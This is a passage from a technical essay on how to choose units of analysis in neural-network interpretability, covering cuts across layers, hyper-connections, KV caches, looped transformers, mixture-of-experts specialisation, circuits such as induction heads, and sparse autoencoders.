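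$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\, o_i, \qquad \alpha_{\ell,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_\ell \cdot \mathrm{norm}(o_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \exp\big(q_\ell \cdot \mathrm{norm}(o_j)\big)},$$

where $q_\ell$ is a vector that block $\ell$ learns in training and $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales each output to a standard size.

The plain sum of the outputs is no longer enough to continue the computation. Suppose $o_0 = 2$ and $o_1 = 4$. A later block that weights them 0.5 and 0.5 receives 3, and another that weights them 0.9 and 0.1 receives 2.2. If the two outputs swap values, the sum is still 6 and the first block still receives 3, but the second now receives 3.8. The outputs must therefore be stored separately, which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) identifies as the method's main overhead.

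A program can avoid this because $q_\ell$ is fixed after training. As soon as $o_i$ exists, the program can compute what $o_i$ will contribute to every later block. It could add each contribution to a running total for that block and then discard $o_i$. Running sums offer the same alternative in a fully connected network, and in both cases the state is more than a single vector.

Developers often compromise between adding all layer outputs into one sum and keeping each output separate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model with 80 billion parameters, describes groups of eight layers, counting each attention or MLP-type module as a layer. The model adds up the outputs within each group and keeps the sums of finished groups separate. After 20 layers, the cut consists of the initial vector, two finished sums and one partial sum. The architecture determines which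 outputs belong in one node, and an analyst who follows it gets a cut that contains values from different depths.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, changed the stream in another way. They start with $n$ copies of the initial vector and let the network update them as $n$ parallel streams. If the streams form the rows of a matrix $X_\ell$, one layer performs the update

$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\mathrm{res}} X_\ell + (H^{\mathrm{post}})^\top F_\ell\big(H^{\mathrm{pre}} X_\ell\big).$$

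$H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F_\ell$, $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams with each other. In general, a complete cut at this point must include all $n$ rows.

With more than one stream, the network can also learn part of the order of its layers. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two streams. The first layer reads the sum $s$ of both streams and writes its output only to stream 1, while stream 2 carries $s$ forward. The second layer reads only stream 2, so it doesn't depend on the first layer's output, and the two layers can run in either order. Other settings put the layers in sequence, and training can produce arrangements in between. In the dynamic version, the mixing weights depend on the token, so the arrangement can differ between words in the same sentence.

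This design has since reached larger models. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025, *mHC*) found that repeated mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. They stabilised training by making the entries of $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ non-negative and making each row and column sum to one. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a model that uses a modified form of their method with four streams.

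A preliminary experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that the streams cannot be studied separately, as if each were a branch, because mixing them accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 by which hyper-connections reduced the training loss. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested the streams more directly in *Ablate and Rescue*, noting that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two of its streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of the two and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired.

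Averaged over layers, restoring one stream repaired between 58 and 84 per cent of the damage. The streams were not interchangeable, since restoring stream 3 while stream 1 stayed at zero repaired 82 per cent, but restoring stream 1 while stream 3 stayed at zero repaired only 67 per cent. In this model, three streams carry most of what all four do, though none of these averages came close to full repair.

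These results come from one small model with little factual knowledge. Only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed the check that the model could give the answer. Peng and colleagues also froze the mixing weights during each intervention at the values they had without it. Those weights normally depend on the streams, so the experiment measures what the streams carry when the weights are fixed, but not how the streams change the weights.

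### Tokens and layers form a grid

The discussion so far treated each layer as if it handled one position, but each layer of a language model handles a sequence of positions. If we count attention and MLP together as one block, causal attention lets block $\ell$ at position $t$ read the output of block $\ell - 1$ at position $t$ and all earlier positions, but no later ones.

Take a model with two blocks and a text of three tokens. We can describe a run's progress by three numbers, each giving how many blocks a position has completed. There are $3^3 = 27$ such triples. A position can complete its second block only after every earlier position has completed its first, so no triple may have a 0 before a 2. This excludes seven triples:

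$$020,\quad 021,\quad 022,\quad 002,\quad 012,\quad 102,\quad 202.$$

That leaves 20 possible stages of progress, through which a run can take 57 different routes. Here are two of them:

| Steps completed | Layer by layer | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 200 |
| 3 | 111 | 210 |
| 4 | 211 | 220 |
| 5 | 221 | 221 |
| 6 | 222 | 222 |

At stage 111, the only stored values that the layer-by-layer run still needs are the three outputs of block 1. The token-by-token run never reaches this stage, but at stage 221 it also holds all three outputs of block 1, because its next step, computing block 2 at the last position, uses them.

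The same reasoning covers any number of blocks. Just before the last position of a text goes through block $\ell + 1$, a run must hold the output of block $\ell$ at every position. It no longer needs anything shallower, but it may also hold deeper values. If the model in the example had a third block, a token-by-token run would also hold the outputs of block 2 at the first two positions just before the third position goes through block 2, since the third position will read them later, in block 3. So a weaker version of the layer argument is still correct, because every run holds the whole row at some moment, though possibly alongside values from deeper rows.

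Both routes correspond to things real systems do. In *From Tokens to Layers*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of processing a prompt with the same network. In the standard one, a server splits the prompt into chunks, typically of 256 or 512 tokens, and takes each chunk through all the layers before starting the next. In their method, the server takes the whole prompt through one group of layers at a time. This cut the wait for the first word of a reply by up to 70 per cent, mainly because the server no longer had to reload the same weights for every chunk.

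This is a problem for anyone who wants to read a network's structure from the states of a particular run. Halfway through a prompt, one server holds values at every depth for half the tokens, while the other has processed all the tokens up to the middle layers. A server software update could replace one set of states with the other without changing any weights. The collection of all possible states is a property of the network, but even in the small example it contains 20 stages, and nothing in the network favors one of them over the others.

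### Generation and the key-value cache

When a model writes text, each new token depends on the finished output at the previous position. This adds an arrow from the top of each column in the grid to the bottom of the next, which leaves only the token-by-token route. A run can then reach seven of the 20 stages.

Future tokens will also attend to earlier positions at every layer, so results computed at all depths remain useful. Attention reads the stream through keys, which determine how much weight a position receives, and values, which determine what information it passes on. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes how the model computes keys and values for every prompt token at every layer and reuses them for each new token. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the key-value cache of a 48-layer model has entries for 48,000 places in the grid. The cache is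 a clear everyday example of a computational state that spans layers.

The cache also works as a cut because, together with the next token, it contains everything the model needs from the earlier text. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports that a model produced exactly the same tokens whether it loaded a stored cache for the beginning of a text or processed that beginning again. For Qwen3-4B, loading the cache took 9 to 50 times less computation. Compressing the cache by rounding its numbers removed the guarantee of identical output.

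The choice of grain matters here too. Once a position's keys and values have been computed, later positions no longer need its stream vector, and the program discards it. If the keys and values are nodes, a generating model never holds a whole row of the stream, only quantities computed from that row, and the row may not be recoverable from them.

Some models do not hold even these for every position. In linear attention, the simplest version keeps a single matrix per head and adds to it at each position,

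$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top,$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value. The next position reads $S_t$ and not the separate keys and values. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) points out that the size of such a state does not depend on the length of the text. In a fully connected network, running sums were a trick that a programmer could use to avoid holding a layer. Here they are part of the architecture, and a token-by-token run never needs the whole row. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), one recent design combines three layers of this kind with one layer of ordinary attention over the full text. In such a model, the weaker form of the layer argument still applies at roughly one layer in four.

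Engineers have also made layers share cached keys and values. *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) describes MiniCache, which merges the keys and values of neighbouring layers when they point in similar directions. It also describes KVSharer, which lets one layer use another's cache, pairing the layers whose caches differ most. Performance reportedly fell only slightly. With either method, attention at two depths reads the same stored vector, so assigning that vector to one layer is a matter of convention.

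### Loops

A looped transformer runs the same stack of layers several times. *LoopCD* (2026) distinguishes the number of layers a model stores from the number it executes. Huginn, for example, stores eight layers but executes 132, because it runs two opening layers once, the next four layers 32 times, and two closing layers once.

A computational graph cannot contain loops, so a layer that runs several times needs a separate node for each execution. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls each execution a virtual layer. It finds that the processing stages repeat in every round, and that each round resembles the full depth of an ordinary model. This repetition is a reason to study all executions of one stored layer together, even though they lie at very different depths. But grouping them this way only partitions the nodes. It doesn't give a cut between input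 and output, because information passes back and forth between the groups.

What a cut must contain depends on the type of loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes carry loops, in which only the loop's state passes the prompt to the next round, from re-read loops, which receive the prompt again in every round. In a carry loop, the state after each round is a complete cut. Huginn uses a re-read loop. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) describes a re-read loop in which an extra layer combines the output of the opening layers with the loop's state before each round.

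The opening layers therefore have a skip connection to every round, so the complete cut consists of their output and the loop's state. The loop's state alone is an incomplete cut, because two prompts could lead to the same state after ten rounds and still diverge in the eleventh.

Some looped models also determine how many rounds to run. *Looped World Models* (2026) presents Mixture-of-Recursions, in which the number of rounds can differ from token to token, as one design within a wider family of looped networks. A row such as "all tokens after round 5" may therefore not exist, because some tokens may have stopped after round 3.

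### Graphs that change with the input

Mayer ran into this problem in 2022 with a much smaller program. It returns $b + c$ if $a$ is true and $b - c$ otherwise, so the value of $a$ decides which operation takes place. He wanted a graph that would express this naturally and could not find one. In the comments, a reader called rvnnt suggested the formula

$$a(b + c) + (1 - a)(b - c),$$

with $a$ equal to 1 or 0. Mayer replied that the formula computes both results, whereas the program computes only one. The same reader also suggested a single node that receives $a$ and returns the right function. Mayer thought this would break down if the two alternatives were larger graphs with different nodes and connections.

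He left the problem unsolved and went on to neural networks, writing that their graph stays the same when the input changes. That is true of the networks he had in mind, but many large language models now use a mixture of experts. In place of one MLP, each layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Lee and colleagues tested, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, which allows about 1.4 trillion possible choices per token at each layer.

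An analyst can follow rvnnt's formula and draw all 128 experts, giving weight zero to those that the router does not select. This produces one fixed graph, so any complete cut of it is complete for every input. But Mayer's objection applies, since 120 of the 128 experts contribute nothing.

The alternative is to draw a different graph for each input, with only the experts that run. A set of nodes may then be a complete cut for one input but miss a path for another. If a run stops after the router has chosen but before the experts have finished, the state must also include the router's choice as well as the values, because the choice determines which nodes come next.

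This is a limited problem for a mixture of experts, because whichever experts run, their outputs go back into the same residual stream. Later computation doesn't use the router's choice directly, so the stream after each layer is a complete cut for every input, and only the cuts inside the routed part vary. This depends on the alternatives rejoining at a known place. It works less well when tokens run for different numbers of rounds, and it does not give Mayer the general notation he was looking for.

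### Mayer's proposed test

Mayer suggested using feature visualisation to test whether the additional cuts contain anything worth finding. In this technique, a researcher adjusts an image until it activates some part of an image network as strongly as possible, then looks at the image for clues about what that part detects. Mayer proposed doing this for directions in a cut that spans several layers of a convolutional network. If his idea had merit, some of these directions should produce recognisable features.

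Neither his post nor its comments mention anyone running the test. A commenter, Jalex S, asked how complex a computation would have to be for a cut to reveal something that was hard to find in a layer, but no one answered.

A recognisable image would not be enough to support the proposal. Suppose the cut contains activations $a$ from one layer and $b$ from a later one. The researcher would look for an image that maximises

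$$u \cdot a + v \cdot b$$

for some chosen vectors $u$ and $v$. If the first term dominates, the result is just an ordinary visualisation of the earlier layer. The researcher would have to compare it with the images that $u$ and $v$ produce separately, and show that the combination picks out something that neither does alone. The activations at the two depths would also need a common scale. Attention Residuals faces the same difficulty, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* explains that the model normalises earlier outputs so that their size alone does not determine their weight.

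The choice of network also matters, because in a plain stack of layers, if $a$ is a complete layer, $b$ is a function of $a$ and adds no information. A network with parallel branches would be a fairer test, because a cut through different depths of two branches can contain activations that do not determine each other. A model with Attention Residuals might be better still. Its blocks take weighted mixtures of outputs from different depths as input, so some directions across layers have a known use. If researchers found nothing meaningful even in those directions, that would count against Mayer's idea more than a failure in an ordinary convolutional network.

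## The case for parts built into the architecture: heads, branches and experts

Developers fix a network's attention heads, MLP blocks, branches and experts before training starts, so two people who study the same model begin with the same list of parts. Anyone looking for meaningful directions in a cut has no such list and must search without knowing how many exist.

A component is usually an incomplete cut, so its value alone does not determine the output. But researchers can ablate it exactly, without changing any other weight or building an approximate model of what it contained.

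### Components add up

The residual stream adds up the outputs of the blocks, and each attention output is in turn a sum over heads. The usual description of attention hides this, because it stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by an output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that one can split the matrix into a block for each head. Each head then multiplies its own result by its own block and adds the product to the residual stream. If $a_{\ell,i}$ is the output of head $i$ in layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP block, the final stream at one token position is

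$$h_{\text{final}} = o_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(m_\ell + \sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{\ell,i}\Big),$$

where $o_0$ is the token's initial vector, or embedding. The model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. If we hold the scale fixed, each component adds a definite amount to each logit, which is its direct effect.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used this sum in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* to study how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP block, so there are 5,200 heads and MLP blocks at the last token position. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks supplied 80 per cent of the positive direct effect on the correct letter, and patching all 45 together recovered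 almost all of the model's performance.

Direct effects leave out any influence that passes through other components. Lieberum and colleagues therefore also patched the 45 components one at a time and measured the total effect. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not fully explain why. A head in layer 24 had a very large total effect, mostly because it supplies information that later heads use to find the correct letter.

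### From layers to paths

Elhage and colleagues made these indirect routes visible by rewriting the network. Suppose the stream is a single number $x$, the first layer adds $a$ times what it receives, and the second adds $b$ times what it receives. The result is

$$(1+b)(1+a)\,x = x + ax + bx + abx.$$

The left side has one factor per layer, and the right side has one term per path from input to output. One path skips both layers, one goes through only the first, one goes through only the second, and one goes through both.

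The same trick works for a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Let $x_s$ indicate which token is at position $s$, let $W_E$ turn tokens into embeddings, and let $W^h_{OV}$ be the matrix that head $h$ applies to the information it moves. If $A^h_{t,s}$ is the weight that head $h$ at position $t$ gives to position $s$, the logits at position $t$ are

$$W_U W_E\, x_t + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, x_s.$$

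The first term is the path that bypasses the heads, and it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each of the other terms describes how a token at $s$ changes the prediction at $t$ through a single head. Since the rows and columns of every matrix in these terms correspond to tokens, Elhage and colleagues could read much of the model's behaviour from its weights.

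With two layers, some paths run through two heads. Each such pair acts as a "virtual attention head", with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and matrix $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$. Two layers of 12 heads give one direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. Chinchilla's 80 layers of 64 heads give $65^{80}$ paths, or about $10^{145}$, even without counting the MLP blocks.

Most of these paths may not matter. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model by recording the attention patterns and then rerunning the model several times with those patterns frozen. In the first rerun, they saved the heads' outputs but did not add them to the stream. In each later rerun, they added the outputs saved from the previous one, so paths could be one head longer each time. The virtual heads improved predictions very little.

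Heads can also change where later heads attend, which the freezing excludes. The main mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in the two-layer model depends on this effect. A first-layer head writes into each position which token came just before it. A second-layer head, called an induction head, uses this information to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. Once "Potter" has followed "Harry", the model can predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. The first-layer head matters because it contributes to the induction head's keys, even if it has no direct effect on the logits.

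The expansion is exact only when the attention patterns and the scale are held fixed. It cannot be carried through an MLP block, because the nonlinear function there does not act on each term of a sum separately. Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLP blocks hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Still, the expansion supports an argument against using the layer as the unit of analysis. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to one. The stream at that point is a complete cut, but it compresses the contributions of all those neurons into one vector. It also has no preferred coordinates, since rotating it and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore prefer to trace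 what each component sends to the others.

### Circuits and the choice of node

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the best-known circuit made of components. It explains how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) summarises the circuit's 26 heads by role. Duplicate-token heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence and suppress "Bob" there. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. If the sentence contains three different names, there is no duplicate and the mechanism stays inactive.

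A list of 26 heads would leave out part of this explanation, which is that the second "Bob" is the trigger and not the first. Showing that requires a separate node for each head at each token position, which makes the graph much larger. For a prompt of 100 tokens, Chinchilla's graph would have 520,000 nodes instead of 5,200. A single node per head also doesn't show whether an earlier component affects the head's queries, keys or values, which is the detail that explains the induction head.

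A node that covers a whole MLP block may have the opposite problem of containing too much. Lieberum and colleagues treated each block at each position as one node only because they did not study the blocks further, and they recommend using neurons or groups of neurons in future work. In Li and Subramani's comparison, neuron circuits differed between tasks but coarse circuits hardly did. This suggests that using smaller nodes could change the conclusions as well as the level of detail.

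Chen, van Stein and Plaat's own method, UNPACK, attributes a prediction to paths between components using a single ordinary run of the model. It starts with each component's direct effect on the chosen logit and works backwards. For a head, it first divides the credit among the positions that the head reads, according to how far the information from each moved the output towards the target token. It then divides each position's share among the earlier components that wrote to the stream there. This second step is possible because the stream is a sum. If $c_{ks}$ is what component $k$ wrote at position $s$, the attention score between positions $q$ and $s$ splits into

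$$\langle X_q, X_s\rangle = \sum_k \langle X_q, c_{ks}\rangle.$$

MLP blocks get the same treatment, with neurons in place of positions. The procedure repeats until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

On GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovered the three connections between groups of heads that the 2023 study had described, including whether each ran through queries, keys or values. It gave the most credit to the correct name on 97 per cent of the prompts. Only the second mention of the repeated name lost credit, and this did not happen in sentences with three different names. Chen, van Stein and Plaat found the same loss of credit in five other models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

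These tests all use one task whose answer was already known. The method also needs a convention for assigning credit, because an attention score depends on a query and a key together and there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. One version of UNPACK assigns all the credit to the key side, while another gives a third each to queries, keys and values. The paths therefore depend partly on the version, whereas the terms of Elhage and colleagues' expansion are fixed once the attention patterns are frozen.

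### Components with several functions

The main objection to components is that many of them do several unrelated things. Researchers call such components polysemantic. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting features share them. Sharing causes little interference if the features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues found that in their one-layer models, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because it computes where to attend separately from what to copy. Conversely, one function can be spread over several components. For example, a head may not attend to a token because another head already attends to it and performs the same function.

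A simple description of what a head does can also fail outside the examples that suggested it. In Chinchilla, the heads that select the correct letter in multiple-choice questions seemed to use a feature like "the $n$th item in a list". When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this description only partly explained the heads' behaviour.

A coarse part can still be useful. Someone looking for where to intervene to change an answer can use Chinchilla's 45 components without knowing everything else they do. But a part's importance for one task doesn't show that it exists for that task. A head with ten functions may be necessary for all ten, and ablating it while testing only one would not reveal the other nine.

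A dense MLP block is harder to justify as a unit of analysis because it runs on every token and contributes to nearly everything the model does. Architectures that divide the block into separate parts might provide better units.

### Branches in image networks

Image networks gave the first encouraging results. AlexNet splits some of its layers into branches. According to *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022), researchers noticed early on that these branches learned to detect different kinds of image features, although nothing in the training required this.

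In *Branch Specialization* (2021), Voss and colleagues studied the same tendency in InceptionV1, an image classifier whose layers divide into parallel branches. According to the summary in Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, all 30 curve-related features in one layer were in one of its four branches. Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop in training explains this. Later neurons in a branch receive input only from earlier neurons in that branch, so once a branch contains a few features of one kind, related features become easier to build there than elsewhere.

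The later layers of InceptionV1 were harder to study because their neurons are more polysemantic. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, addressed this with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. He reports examples of specialisation in five consecutive later layers, in the branch with 5×5 filters and in one with 1×1 filters.

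Bozoukov also describes a circuit that links the 5×5 branches of successive layers. The architecture does not impose this link, because the branches rejoin after each layer and the next layer's branches can take input from all of them. If the pattern is general, the natural unit would be a chain of branches connected by training rather than a single branch. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and Bozoukov needed learned features to see the specialisation.

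### What experts specialise in

A mixture-of-experts model divides its MLP blocks more sharply, because a router selects which experts run for each token. The simplest way to study an expert is to count the tokens it receives. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) counts them by language and classifies an expert as exclusive to a language if that language dominates the tokens it receives. These counts describe an expert's inputs but not what it does with them.

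*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) also examined experts' outputs. For each expert in selected layers of three models, the study collected the 20 text passages in which the expert made its largest contribution to the residual stream. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's role, and a second model used it to distinguish passages where that expert was active from passages where others were. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, and another completed chemical word endings such as "-amine".

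Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects such as biology. In a further test, they had a language model write new sentences using only the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B. In most cases, the described expert was among the top eight in its layer by direct effect on the target word. When the sentences were written for other experts, the router left it unselected 80 per cent of the time. The descriptions evidently predict routing, but it is less clear that they predict effects, because OLMoE runs eight experts per token and a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert.

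Herbst and colleagues also compare the tokens each expert promotes with the average for its layer, after sorting the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. In late layers, experts differed from the average much more on the fine clusters than on the coarse ones, which they take as evidence against broad specialists. But merging clusters can never increase their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The method therefore partly produces the higher scores on fine clusters, even though the coarse clusters are not exact mergers of the fine ones.

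In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion, partly from the same model. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would occupy about 16.6. Each expert's features occupied an average of 10.8 clusters in the tested layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in that of gpt-oss-20b.

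Lasy and colleagues infer that an expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics. They suggest this reduces interference, since unrelated topics rarely occur together and so can share an expert's neurons. But predicting a single cluster per expert is very strict. With 50 clusters, even a purely medical expert might need several, for anatomy, diseases and procedures. The averages are also well below the random figure, so the experts have some coherence.

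Herbst and colleagues described the passages in which an expert contributed most, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked for everything that predicts its selection. Both sets of results would fit an expert that contributes strongly to closing brackets and weakly to twenty other tasks. The one-sentence description would then correctly describe its main contribution, but would be a poor guide to what else might break if someone removed the expert.

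### Are experts cleaner units than neurons?

Sparse routing might make the neurons inside experts easier to interpret, even if each expert has several functions. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found that toy models have less superposition when a smaller share of their experts is active at once. Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons.

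A single neuron in an expert was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed more than one. The gap was wider in models with sparser routing. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token.

However, the comparison favours experts in two ways. First, the classifier for an expert received only tokens routed to that expert, so the tokens were already partly sorted. Second, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result over all experts in all layers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 48 layers of 128 experts, that means the best of 6,144 candidates, while a dense model has one candidate per layer. Their finding shows that a mixture-of-experts model often contains a neuron dedicated to a concept somewhere, but it is weaker evidence about the typical neuron.

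Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, instead ranked every expert neuron by how much it contributed in each of several domains, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese text. The score for neuron $i$ of expert $e$ is

$$I_i^e = \Big(\sum_t \big[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \lVert w_i^e \rVert,$$

where $p^e(t)$ is the weight that the router gives the expert on token $t$, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_i^e$ is the vector through which the neuron writes to the stream. In six models, they selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent.

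Because the score includes the router's weight, the neurons could overlap just because the same experts ran. Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, but chosen at random. The real overlap was higher by 22 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. So when an expert processes text from a domain, it tends to rely on particular neurons.

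Those neurons are unevenly spread over experts that also serve other domains. For a given domain, 13 to 23 per cent of experts held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons selected for that domain alone. This explains how studies could find that experts favour certain domains without finding clear boundaries between them. It also implies that a researcher who wants to isolate the part of a model that handles medicine should select neurons from many experts.

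Zhou and colleagues compressed GLM-4.7-Flash by keeping the most important 75 per cent of neurons across all experts. Its average score was 2.91 percentage points higher than with a method that removes whole experts. This is some evidence for using neurons rather than experts as the unit of analysis, but a method that can choose individual neurons has more freedom in what it keeps, so it could score higher even if the neurons mean nothing by themselves.

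### Paths through experts

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, accept that single experts have several functions and propose studying the sequence of experts that a token passes through. They recorded the top-ranked expert at each layer for 500 instances of the colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colon followed visibly different paths when it introduced a Python type, a clause or the minutes in a time of day. Routing within a single layer can also depend on context. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the experts used for the word "bank" differed by 86 per cent between texts about rivers and texts about finance.

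Ye and colleagues grouped about 10 million tokens by their path through the experts in nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. The groups were often coherent across languages. For example, one contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. But with 32 experts per layer, there are $32^9$ possible paths, or about 35 trillion. Tokens that share experts at nine layers in a row would probably resemble each other more than tokens that share an expert at one, even if paths had no special role.

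A control experiment partly answers this. A router multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, so Ye and colleagues could split the stream exactly into a component that affects the router's choice and a perpendicular one that cannot. They clustered tokens by each component, again over nine layers, and at least 95 per cent of the clusters were interpretable in both cases. Samples of 10 tokens from the perpendicular component's clusters contained 1.1 distinct tokens on average, so they were mostly repetitions of one word, compared with 4.3 for the component that affects routing. That component thus seems to reflect a token's function in its context more than its spelling.

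Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from the same property of routers. Tokens with similar residual stream vectors must receive similar router scores, so they tend to use the same experts. An expert's specialisation therefore reflects how the model arranges its residual stream, and Wang et al. argue that explaining the experts is at least as hard as explaining that arrangement. An analyst who chose to study experts would still have to study the stream.

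They also found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt do not predict those it uses while writing the answer. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts sometimes used nearly identical experts, yet experts not used during reading mattered during writing. Descriptions based only on existing text, like those of Herbst and colleagues, may therefore miss some of what an expert does during generation.

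### Training for separate functions

If ordinary training gives experts mixed functions, developers could try to train them to be separate, but common practice tends to work against this. Many developers add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts so that none goes unused. Lasy and colleagues note that a small training batch may contain only a few subjects, and the penalty then pushes tokens from one subject to many experts instead of letting experts specialise. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show mathematically, for a simplified version of the penalty, that it keeps the router from using whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. They suggest that this is why models trained with balancing over small batches can end up using the same experts for every topic.

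*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes a router designed for interpretation. It sends each token to experts according to how similar the token is to each expert's anchor. In a model with 559 million parameters and 256 experts per layer, the experts developed recognisable grammatical and semantic categories, and the model's predictions on the test set were no worse than with an ordinary router.

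The ordinary router produced equally coherent experts when trained with the same recipe, so the special design was not responsible for the coherence. The recipe may have helped, but the two coherence scores measure only whether the tokens sent to an expert are related. An expert could still do several unrelated things with related tokens.

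## The case for features that span several layers

Since a single component may do several jobs, many researchers look for features in the activations instead, using sparse autoencoders like those that Bozoukov trained on the branches of InceptionV1. A standard sparse autoencoder works on one layer. If $h$ is the residual stream at that layer for one token, the autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

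where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $f$ usually has many more entries than $h$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert w_i\rVert,$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, that is, column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so most entries of $f$ end up at zero.

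A feature in this sense belongs to one layer. To follow it through an 18-layer model, a researcher needs 18 autoencoders and then has to match the entries in each autoencoder's dictionary to those in the next.

### Why one feature gets many entries

Blocks in a transformer only add to the residual stream, so a feature usually remains there after the layer that computed it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical case with five consecutive layers. Two features are present at all five, and MLP blocks combine them into a third that is present at the last three. Separate autoencoders for each layer would need $5 + 5 + 3 = 13$ entries. Most causal arrows between these entries would show only that a feature causes itself one layer later.

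A network can also compute a feature over several layers. Since the residual stream is a sum, two consecutive blocks are almost parallel branches, except that the later one can also read what the earlier one wrote. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, training can split one step between two blocks. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition.

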